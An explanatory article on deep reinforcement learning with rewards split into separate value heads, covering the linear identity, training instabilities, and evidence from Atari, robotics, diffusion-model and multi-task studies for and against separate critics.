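# Splitting rewards into separate value heads in deep reinforcement learning: training failures and what the heads reveal

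## How an agent learns from a reward made of several parts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a formula, usually written by the designer, produces after each action. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this. Very often the formula is a sum. A walking robot, for example, might gain points for forward speed, lose some for energy use and lose many more for falling over. Standard algorithms train on the total, but some systems keep the component rewards separate and learn a value prediction for each. They typically use one network whose lower layers, the shared trunk, feed several outputs, called heads. Researchers disagree about whether the extra predictions make training easier or give it more ways to fail, and about how much the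 heads reveal about why the agent acts as it does.

### States, returns and values

In Lunar Lander, a small simulated game, the agent has to set a spacecraft down on a pad. At every step the simulator supplies a state made up of eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions (main engine, left engine, right engine, nothing). According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, each frame of main-engine burn subtracts 0.3 points and each frame of a side engine subtracts 0.03. A crash scores −100 on the final step and coming to rest scores +100. Smaller "shaping" rewards guide learning along the way, for example by rewarding the agent for approaching the pad slowly and upright.

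A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The return is the reward that the agent collects from some moment onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

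The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. It depends on the policy, so a burn just above the pad has a high Q-value if a competent policy takes over and a low one if the policy fires engines at random. The value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of the Q-values over the actions π would choose. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, explains it as how much better an action is than one drawn at random from the policy.

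### Bootstrapping and why it can go wrong

An agent could learn Q-values by waiting until each episode ends and adding up what it got. Most methods bootstrap: they train each prediction towards the reward just received plus the agent's own current estimate for the next state. Suppose a landing takes three steps (burn, burn, coast to rest), γ is 0.9, shaping is switched off and every estimate starts at zero. After the first landing, the estimate for the final coast becomes 100. On the next attempt the second burn gets a target of −0.3 + 0.9 × 100 = 89.7, and on the one after that the first burn gets −0.3 + 0.9 × 89.7 = 80.43. News of the landing moves back one step per attempt. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the estimate for the next state is the highest Q-value available there, so the target is

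$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This works well when the agent can keep a table with one entry per state and action. A neural network has no separate entries, so when training raises the prediction for one state, it also shifts the predictions for similar states, including the next state, which supplies the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with two states whose values are w and 2w, where w is the only learned number. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. If training updates only the first state, each update changes w in proportion to γ·2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w. For any γ above one half, this pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and reaches about 2,200 times its starting value after a hundred updates.

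The "deadly triad" of the title consists of bootstrapping, function approximation (such as a neural network) and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the targets. The algorithm either refreshes this copy occasionally or moves it slowly toward the original. This keeps the target steady for a while, but in the two-state example w still diverges, only more slowly.

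Taking the maximum over actions is awkward when actions are continuous, such as a throttle setting. Actor-critic methods avoid this by training two networks, a critic that predicts values and an actor that serves as the policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, or makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, also clips the training objective to remove the incentive for very large policy changes in a single update. GRPO, a method popular for language models, drops the critic and scores each response against others to the same prompt, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes.

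### The linear identity

Everything so far treats the reward as one number. Now let it be a weighted sum of m component rewards, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, and let $Q_i^\pi$ be the Q-value that counts only component i. Then for any fixed policy π,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

The proof writes out the definition and then uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

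$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$
$$= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof in full. The components can be related in any way, including by correlation, and each can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, provided that the total is a weighted sum and the discount factor is the same throughout. The same argument covers state values and advantages.

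This is easy to check with the three-step landing if the raw components are counts of landings, crashes and frames of main-engine burn, with weights of 100, −100 and −0.3.

| Step | Action | Landed | Crashed | Burn frames | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | main engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | main engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Return at γ = 0.9 | | 0.81 | 0 | 1.9 | 80.43 |

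Weighting and summing the component returns gives 100 × 0.81 − 100 × 0 − 0.3 × 1.9 = 80.43, which matches the total column. The weighted sum also matches the expected total return when the outcome is random. If the same policy comes to rest only 80% of the time and crashes otherwise, the component values are 0.648, 0.162 and 1.9, and their weighted sum is 48.03. Weighting the total returns of the two outcomes (80.43 and −81.57) by their probabilities and summing them also gives 48.03.

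The identity requires every component to be valued under the same policy. Suppose each component instead gets the value it would have if the agent pursued that component alone after the first burn. Landing is still worth 81, since the craft would burn again and settle, and the crash value is 0. But the agent saves the most fuel by never burning again, so the fuel value is −0.3 instead of −0.57. The sum is now 80.7, which no policy can earn, because it counts the landing but not the fuel for the further burn that landing requires. In this case the error is a harmless 0.27 points. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) prove the identity for a policy that acts uniformly at random, and note that the sum of separately optimal values generally differs from the true optimum.

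The component values also don't include the weights, so a designer can recalculate a policy's value under new weights without retraining anything. If the weight on fuel use were ten times as large, the successful landing above would be worth 81 − 5.7 = 75.3. That figure describes the old policy under the new weight. An agent trained with the new weight might well fly differently, and MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the old component values give no information about how.

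### Four ways to use the parts

Systems that keep the components separate differ mainly in what they do with the separate predictions.

The most direct design gives each component a head and adds the heads' Q-values to choose an action. In the lander, the network would output a landing value, a crash value and a fuel value for each of the four actions, and the agent would take the action with the highest weighted sum, called the composite value. Russell and Zimdars studied an early form, with a subagent for each component, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). The Hybrid Reward Architecture is a deep-learning version. MacGlashan and colleagues' SAC-D applies the idea to actor-critic learning, where the composite value trains the actor.

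Multi-critic methods combine advantages. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm, and sorts its rewards into three groups: locomotion, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts. Each group has its own critic, and foot contacts are kept separate because their rewards are much sparser than the others. The method normalises each critic's advantages, adds them up and makes one PPO update to one policy. Normalising departs from the identity because it changes the relative weights of the rewards. If landing advantages typically vary by 20 points and fuel advantages by 0.2, rescaling both to the same spread makes fuel count a hundred times more, relative to landing, than the designer's weights implied. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025)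 avoids this by dividing all the component advantages by one common factor, which preserves their ratios. Its critic is a single network with one head per reward term.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning does not fix one set of weights for the parts of the reward. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is Lunar Lander with its reward left as a list of four numbers, for the crash or landing, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. One user may care about fuel and another only about a safe landing, so the aim is to learn a policy, or a set of policies, that can serve either. The ideal result is the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Many of these methods still use scalarisation, which turns the list into one number by a weighted sum, but they let the weights change.

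All of these designs take the list of components as given. Other methods start from the total alone and have to discover the parts. Infinitely many splits add up to the same total, so these methods need an extra criterion to rule out unhelpful ones. For example, dividing the lander's reward into three equal thirds yields three heads that all predict the same thing. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises one proposal, from Grimm and Singh, that a policy pursuing one part should be able to obtain it and should not collect the other parts in doing so. The equal thirds fail this criterion because any policy that earns one of them earns all three.

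### What counts as a training instability

"Unstable" covers several different failures in this literature, and a method can cure one while leaving another untouched.

The plainest training failure is that value estimates grow far beyond anything the agent could earn. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with three runs each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called it "soft divergence" when a run's estimates passed 100. This happened in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning and least often in the variants that took their value estimates from a target network. Estimates often climbed past a million and then came back below 100, and they didn't grow without limit in any run, so a large estimate at one moment is weak evidence that training has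 failed for good. Separate heads allow a sharper test, because a head for a pure penalty should never predict a positive number. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found huge positive predictions for penalties in one of their lander agents.

Performance can also rise and then fall. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures the fall as drawdown, the gap between the current score and the best score so far. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated auction, all three runs of an actor-critic method at one learning rate improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. At a learning rate ten times lower, no run collapsed within 500 epochs, but learning was so slow that the runs may not have reached the point where collapse begins.

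A policy can get stuck, repeating the same behaviour whatever the situation. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) describes one way this happens in PPO. The policy network's internal features lose their variety until it gives the same action probabilities in every state. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. The action probabilities stayed well spread out, so checking for a fall in randomness, the usual sign of a stuck policy, would not have revealed the problem. An agent can also get stuck without any numerical failure, by converging smoothly on a bad target.

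A component is dead when its head no longer provides information of its own, because the head's output has become constant or copies another head's. A constant output can be correct, however, as when a lander has stopped crashing and its crash value is near zero in every state it visits. The head has failed only if its predictions stay flat while the component's actual returns vary.

The same algorithm with the same settings can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Averages can hide these failures. For example, two runs that score 200 and 0 average 100, which neither run scored. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports the spread of the middle half of runs and the average result among the worst ones, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures to compare reward functions. The three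 runs per setting in *Zero Collapse* are enough to show that the collapse happens, but give only a rough idea of how often.

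## The case for learning each reward separately

Supporters of separate value heads argue that they help a network while it is still learning, because the component values are often easier to predict than the total value, and because a shared trunk learns more from several predictions than from one. Splitting the reward would not help a network that could already predict values perfectly, since the weighted component values add up to that total.

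### Smaller prediction problems

In a test task from van Seijen and colleagues, an agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid and earns 1 point for each of five fruits, which are placed at random among ten possible spots. The agent's future reward depends on its position and on which spots still hold fruit. Ten spots can hold up to five fruits in 638 different patterns, so with 100 positions there are up to 63,800 situations. If the agent is rewarded for only one fruit, its future reward depends only on its position and whether that fruit is still there, so there are only 200 situations.

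Separate heads make learning easier only if each one ignores the other fruits. The value of one fruit under the whole agent's policy would depend on all the others, because they affect where the agent goes first. The Hybrid Reward Architecture uses this simplification, although the resulting learning target generally doesn't lead to the best policy for the full task.

Van Seijen and colleagues compared the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) with a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard deep version of Q-learning. Both agents used the same network, with 110 binary inputs for the agent's position and the fruits, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads with four Q-values each, and a fixed last layer that adds up the heads. DQN trained on the error in the sum, whereas HRA trained each head on the error for its own fruit. HRA performed clearly better, with the step size and discount factor tuned separately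 for each method.

Separate heads also made it easy to add knowledge about the task. The Hybrid Reward Architecture improved when each head received only the agent's position and the input for its own fruit, while DQN did worse on the same pruned network. Building in the knowledge that a head's value is zero once its fruit is gone produced another large improvement. The heads then had so little left to learn that the researchers removed the hidden layer, which turned each head into a lookup table.

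The architecture's best-known result is on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the architecture's score both from the game's usual start and from random points in a human player's game. They also ran A3C, an actor-critic algorithm with a single value prediction.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
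| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, given raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

Much of this depends on domain knowledge. The Pac-Man agent used close to 1,800 value functions, stored as tables rather than learned by deep heads. Each table was for reaching one location on one of the game's four maps and covered about a thousand states, compared with roughly 10^77 for the whole screen. To value a pellet, the agent looked up the table for the pellet's location and multiplied the entry by the pellet's points. The researchers also wrote code to extract every object's position, added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost, built in exploration bonuses, and rescaled the point-scoring values after the ghost values overwhelmed them in an earlier version.

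The A3C rows show that object positions alone don't explain the score, but they don't separate the effect of splitting the reward from the effects of the tables and the exploration bonuses. Van Seijen and colleagues write that a deep network for such small problems "hurts more than it helps". The result is good evidence that small value functions are easy to learn, but little evidence about heads on a shared trunk. The fruit task is far simpler, but it is a better test of shared-trunk heads because its networks are identical.

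### Separate horizons and endings

A single value prediction forces every reward component to share one discount factor and one rule for when an episode ends. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, had a practical reason to avoid this. Their agent played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with points so rare that ordinary agents hardly ever find them. They added a curiosity bonus that is large when the screen looks unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and used the size of the imitator's errors.

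The agent's value estimates should stop counting future points at "game over" but keep counting future curiosity rewards. If future points still counted after "game over", the agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. If future curiosity rewards stopped counting, a failed jump towards a secret room would lose all the later ones, and the agent would become too cautious. One head can't follow both rules, because it gives a single estimate for the next state without separating the value of each reward. Burda and colleagues therefore trained one head for points and one for curiosity, and added the two values.

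Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999, so that the agent looked further ahead, greatly improved performance, but also raising the one for curiosity rewards made it worse. Letting the curiosity return continue past "game over" increased the number of rooms the agent explored, though its average score stayed about the same.

When both rewards had the same ending and a discount factor of 0.99, a single head did slightly better than two. Burda and colleagues had expected two heads to help even in this case, because the second head supplies an extra training signal. In this experiment, the benefit of separate heads came from being able to treat the rewards differently.

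### Extra training signal for the trunk

The extra signal seems to matter in longer tasks where success is rare. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on kitchen chores. An attempt can last 1,200 steps, and a critic trained only on final success has little to learn from. The paper divides one chore into five subgoals: lifting a pan, getting it into the sink, lifting a sponge, placing it in the pan and turning on the tap. The critic predicts a value for every subgoal at every step. The reward for each subgoal is −1 per step until the robot completes it, and a small bonus afterwards. The policy trains on a sum of the values of the remaining subgoals, but it never receives the subgoals as input.

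In one variant, the critic learned all the subgoal values but the policy used only the final one. The policy had the same objective as in ordinary training on final success, but it did substantially better on the kitchen chores. Learning to predict the intermediate values must therefore have improved the prediction of the final one. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that a state far from the end of the chore may be close to the next subgoal, so the trunk learns useful features there long before the final value is accurate.

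That variant still had information about subgoals that the ordinary agent lacked. A fairer baseline adds up the subgoal rewards first and trains one critic on the total. Saxena and colleagues prove the linear identity for this case, so the two designs would be equivalent with exact values and fixed weights. In practice, the single critic failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere. Of the recent experiments, this one comes closest to testing the central claim, but the split agent also changes its weights as the robot completes subgoals and caps each head's training target, and the identity covers neither step.

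Another experiment, by Saxena and colleagues, removed policy learning from the comparison by freezing a policy trained by imitation. The policy proposed four candidate moves at a time, and a critic chose the best. On a tea-tray chore, success rose from 23% without a critic to 55% with the subgoal critic. On a task of hanging a tool on a stand, it rose from 32% to 77%. A critic trained on the same data, but only on final success, reached 23% and 44%. On the pan chore, both critics reached 28%. The subgoal critic had some advantage in these tests because it received information about which subgoals were complete as it chose. With 64 candidates instead of four, its success fell to 22% on the tea tray and 40% on the tool.

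The same study also tests two competing rewards instead of a chain of subgoals. A simulated pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into position without touching an obstacle. The split version predicts the task reward with one head and the safety penalty with the other, while the baseline trains one critic on their weighted sum. At safety weights of 0.1 and 1, the final success rates were similar. At 5 and above, the single critic's success rate fell almost to zero, whereas the split version declined moderately at 5 and still made some progress at 10. At a weight of 5, touching the obstacle subtracts 25 points per step, while finishing the task adds 5. Saxena and colleagues attribute the difference to the heads' targets, which don't contain the weight and so don't become harder to learn when it is large. However, the published algorithms differ in another way that complicates the comparison,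 since the split version caps the targets for the task reward and the baseline has no cap.

Separate heads have also helped in training image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) turned such a model into a critic that predicts, from a half-finished image, how well the final image will score. They trained on three equally weighted rewards. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preference, and GenEval checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right arrangement. They compared a critic that had a small head for each reward on a shared trunk with one that used a single head for all three.

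| Reward | Separate heads | Shared head | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.2896 | 0.2804 | 3% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.3441 | 0.3138 | 10% |
| GenEval | 0.4986 | 0.4238 | 18% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to the rewards' different scales and to reduced interference, since each head can learn its own scale and offset. The comparison is direct because both versions use the same trunk. But they don't report the spread across random seeds, so the small CLIP difference could be noise, though the GenEval gain is less likely to be.

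### Robots with several critics

Robot designers tend to have a more practical motive, since balancing a dozen reward terms by hand is slow. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* tests how much that balance matters for a walking robot with an arm. The researchers multiplied all the locomotion rewards, or all the manipulation rewards, by 5 and by 10. The robot learned only the task with the enlarged rewards when it was trained with a single critic, but the scaling made little difference with separate critics.

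The method's normalisation explains this, because it cancels any factor that multiplies a whole group of rewards. A single critic gives only one advantage, so the groups can't be rescaled separately. The drawback of the normalisation is that a designer can't make walking count for more by enlarging its rewards.

In simulation, the full controller also guided the robot's hand along a semicircular path more accurately than rival controllers did. Its average position error was 1.8 cm when the robot was standing, compared with 3.9 cm for the next best controller, and 3.6 cm compared with 4.4 cm when it was walking. These figures show that the whole system works, but they don't show that the separate critics are the reason, because the rivals differed in much more than their critics.

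In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL*, Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to move chairs by pushing and pulling. A robot that never touches the chair never receives the reward for moving it, so they added a reward for bringing the hand close to promising contact points. Without this contact reward, no attempt succeeded. But if the contact reward stays strong, the robot concentrates on touching the chair and tips it over more often. Their critic has a shared trunk and three heads, for the task, exploration and smooth movement. Partway through training, the weight on exploration falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

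Separate heads suit a schedule like this because they remain usable when the weights change, whereas a single critic has to learn the value of the new total reward. Tolomei and colleagues compared a single critic with three heads, running both setups with and without the schedule over five random seeds. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds, in percentage points.

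| | Fixed weights | Scheduled weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One critic | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Three heads | 4.2 | 0.98 |

Three heads with the schedule had the highest success rate on the chair task, at 94.1%. With fixed weights, the heads more than halved the spread in results, but the schedule alone reduced it more and left the heads little to improve. Tolomei and colleagues describe the single critic with a schedule as unstable and highly variable, which is hard to reconcile with its spread of 1.2 points. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 40 of 58 attempts (69%). Ordinary PPO also solved a third task, opening a dishwasher, though it held the arm closer to its joint limits.

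In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave each reward component its own branch of the value network and used a language model to schedule the branches' weights. The language model writes a set of weighting rules before training, then picks one every 100 rounds based on how each component is doing. Across six simulated robots, the method earned on average 6.48% more reward than PPO.

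That figure reflects several changes, including an extra reward that the language model writes to help the robot learn. Without that reward, the average gain in Huang and colleagues' results falls to about 4.3%. An earlier method with separate branches and one fixed weighting rule gained only about 1% on average and did worse than PPO on two of the six robots. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra reward and how the newer method chooses the weights, rather than from the separate branches themselves.

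### Why the humanoid comparison can't settle it

*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) has the boldest claim in its title, but its comparison is the hardest to interpret. Yardımcı trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and to reach for targets with its right arm. One run used a single critic for both tasks, and the other used separate critics for the legs and the arm. In the standing test, the robot with two critics made a valid reach for 65.2% of targets, compared with 53.8% for the robot with one. It also took an average of 6.5 simulation steps to reach a target, compared with 22.6.

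Part of that gap came from the test, which pinned the robot's fingers open even though the single-critic robot had spent most of its training controlling them. When Yardımcı let it move its fingers again, its success rate rose to 59.4% and its average time fell to 8.3 steps. In the walking test, the two robots were then almost level, at 62.5% and 63.1%. The samples were also small. The published rates for the original standing test imply about 43 valid reaches from 66 targets for the two-critic robot and 21 from 39 for the single-critic robot. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 10 percentage points, so chance alone could plausibly produce the 11-point gap.

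More targets would fix the sampling problem but not the training runs, which differed in several ways besides the critic:

- **Update rule.** The single-critic run added the leg and arm advantages together and used the total to update both parts of the policy, so a stumble could count against a good reach. In the other run, each part learned only from its own rewards. This could change what the arm learns even if both critics were equally accurate.
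- **Curriculum.** The single-critic run ended its training standing still and practising with its gripper, at level 10 of a 40-level programme. The other run reached the last level of a different, 13-level programme, in which the robot reached for targets while walking.
- **Reward weights.** Forward speed had a weight of 2.5 in one run and 5 in the other, and only the single-critic run had a reward for using the gripper.

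Yardımcı also tested both arms on the legs from the two-critic training, which the single-critic arm had never used, and ran each design only once, without fixing the random seed. The measured gap combines the effects of all these differences with luck, and two runs are not enough to separate them. Yardımcı acknowledges this, and thinks differences in training progress explain the remaining gap at least as well as the critics do.

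Other humanoid projects have swapped the critics within a single method. In one that Yardımcı cites, called CWI, replacing three critics with one increased the hand's tracking error in simulation. Such an experiment has yet to be run for the G1. It would change only the critic, keeping the curriculum, actions, rewards and update rule the same, and use at least three random seeds for each version.

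## The case for learning one summed reward

The linear identity also supports learning one summed reward. Exact component values for the agent's own policy would lead to the same choice of action as an exact total, so separate heads can change behaviour only through the errors a network makes while it learns. Having more values to predict can make those errors worse. A designer who wants only a good policy has no use for the component values beyond their effect on learning.

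### What cancels in a sum

Suppose that in some state the lander's landing head is 4 points too high and its crash head is 4 points too low. The composite value is exactly right, so a single critic with the same total would have nothing to correct. Separate training still counts a squared error of 4² + 4² = 32 and changes the shared trunk to reduce it. In general, if $\varepsilon_i$ is the weighted error of head i, training the heads separately reduces $\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2$, whereas a single critic reduces

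$$\Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j.$$

Separate training ignores the last term, which matters when errors offset or reinforce each other. For example, if four heads are each 1 point too high, separate training counts squared errors that add up to 4, but the composite value is 4 points too high, so its squared error is 16. A network with limited capacity may therefore reduce errors that don't affect any decision and leave ones that do.

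Rewards can also cancel. A walking robot might earn 1 point per step for moving forward and lose 0.9 for effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless walk is worth 100 points for progress and −90 for effort, or 10 in total. If the robot falls unexpectedly and the episode ends, a single critic that predicted 10 has a squared error of 100. Two heads that predicted 100 and −90 have squared errors that add up to 18,100, so one rare event can disturb the trunk far more. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may have protected the ordinary algorithm in Ant, the simulated robot task where their decomposed version did worst.

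### How SAC-D works

SAC-D is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. SAC adds a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability in the choice of action, so that the policy doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. It also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as its target. This counteracts overestimation, which arises because training a policy to choose high-value actions tends to favour actions whose estimated values are too high.

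To adapt SAC, MacGlashan and colleagues give each critic one output per component, plus one for the entropy bonus. A training update then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a past step from the store, with its state s, action a, next state s′ and list of m component rewards.
2. The current policy picks an action a′ for the next state. Every head uses this same action in its target.
3. The entropy bonus, −γα log π(a′|s′), joins the list as component m + 1. The factor α sets its size.
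4. Each critic has its own target network. The algorithm adds up the weighted component values that each of these copies gives for s′ and a′, and selects the copy with the lower total.
5. Each head in both critics moves towards $y_i = r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$, where every $Q_i$ comes from the selected copy.
6. The policy moves towards actions with a high composite value and a high entropy bonus, and the target networks move slightly towards the critics.

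The published pseudocode puts a plus sign before the bonus in step 3, but the paper's formula for SAC subtracts the logarithm, as the version here does.

In step 4, SAC-D takes the values for all components from the copy with the lower total. The obvious design would instead take the lower of the two estimates for each component separately. Suppose one copy predicts 80 for landing and −20 for crashing, and the other predicts 70 and −5. Their totals are 60 and 65, so SAC-D uses 80 and −20. Taking the lower estimate for each component would give 70 and −20, a total of 50, which is lower than either copy's total. Bootstrapping would then pass this underestimate back to earlier states. When all the values come from one copy, the weighted sum of the heads' targets equals the target SAC would have used with the same estimates.

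### The benchmark and its cost

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with three decomposed versions on eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The team only had to expose the reward terms that the simulators already added up, so the total reward stayed the same. They trained each algorithm ten times per task and scored the final policies relative to SAC's average.

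The naive version, which takes the lower estimate for each component separately, did clearly worse than SAC. Correcting this brought SAC-D close to SAC on most tasks, though not on Ant. The third version added CAGrad, a gradient-balancing method that limits how much one head's large errors can dominate updates to the trunk. It slightly outperformed SAC overall, but its scores varied more.

The balanced version's clearest win was on the harder two-legged walker, which has to cross obstacles. The agents collected experience on one machine and trained on another, so a difference in training speed could have changed the data they learned from. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore repeated the walker comparison with one training update per simulation step, and the balanced version still won after a million updates. They don't claim to know when splitting the reward will help.

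They measured training speed on the same walker. The last column converts their figures into the time needed for a million updates.

| Algorithm | Updates per second | Hours per million updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 174 | 1.6 |
| SAC-D | 142 | 2.0 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | 26 | 10.7 |

The extra heads slow training by about 18%, but balancing their gradients with CAGrad makes it almost seven times slower than SAC. Much of that slowdown may be avoidable, because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every update and the researchers used a general-purpose solver for it. Even so, someone who wants only a good policy could use the same computing time to train several SAC agents and keep the best one.

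The comparison is also biased in SAC's favour, because all the versions used settings that other researchers had published for SAC, and MacGlashan and colleagues did not tune them for the decomposed versions. They wanted to show that a designer could add component predictions without losing much performance, and the balanced version did show this. But the results give someone who doesn't need the predictions little reason to add them.

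### Evidence from multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have similarly debated whether simple sums are good enough. The standard method adds up the tasks' losses, which measure the network's errors, and trains on the total. Specialised optimisers instead compute each task's gradient, which determines the change to the network that would reduce that task's loss fastest, and adjust the gradients when they conflict or differ greatly in size.

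*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these optimisers with a plain sum. In its reinforcement learning experiments, one network trained with SAC learned either 10 or 50 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. No optimiser did significantly better than the sum. On 50 tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised methods took more than a week. Another, IMTL, crashed in every run because its numbers grew too large.

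Earlier studies had found that PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, beat plain summation on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues closed the gap by improving the summation baseline. They stored more past experience, penalised large weights in the policy network and changed how the algorithm rescales rewards. An earlier implementation used a moving average to rescale each reward before storing it, so similar events could be stored with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues stored the original rewards and rescaled them only when drawing a batch for training.

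They think specialised optimisers often help by acting as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. In an image task with 40 labels, the plain sum without regularisation started to overfit sooner than most of the specialised methods, but it matched them when its training was stopped early. Regularisation is only a partial explanation, and they don't rule out cases where the sum does worse. They also reused the settings from the 10-task experiment for the 50-task one.

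In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from translation and image tasks, without any reinforcement learning. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of training examples from each language to trace a curve of the best available trade-offs. The specialised optimisers all gave results on that curve, so a fixed weighting could have matched each of them. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the extra computing time to train a deeper model with a weighted sum improved both translations.

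The two studies disagree about how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough with good regularisation, whereas Xin and colleagues found that the best weights could be far from equal. In one experiment with French and Romanian, where Romanian had far fewer examples, weights close to 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages.

Xin and colleagues also found that the choice of learning rate can make comparisons between methods misleading. When they tried only three widely spaced learning rates, which three they chose affected the best result six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A performance gap between one critic and several can therefore be much larger than the spread across seeds and still come from a learning rate that happens to suit one method.

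Later work has mostly turned to choosing the weights. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat specialised optimisers, and describes finding good weights efficiently as a major open problem. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that equal weights can leave some tasks with poor results. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) argues that a naive sum is often insufficient because improving one task can directly harm another.

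If two tasks have gradients of equal size, CAGrad and several other methods weight them equally, just as a plain sum would. This result, from *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), helps explain why balancing sometimes makes no difference. It fits the SAC-D experiments, where MacGlashan and colleagues expect CAGrad to help most when the components' returns differ greatly in size.

These studies offer only indirect support for learning a single summed reward. Each Meta-World task has its own goal and experience, and the agent works on one task at a time, whereas in a reward with several components, every action affects all of them at once. The studies also support summing losses, which is different from summing rewards. An agent with separate heads can sum their losses too, as SAC-D does without CAGrad. The multi-task results therefore suggest trying summed losses before adding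 gradient balancing, but they don't show that one critic is better than several.

### Whether one number can express the goal

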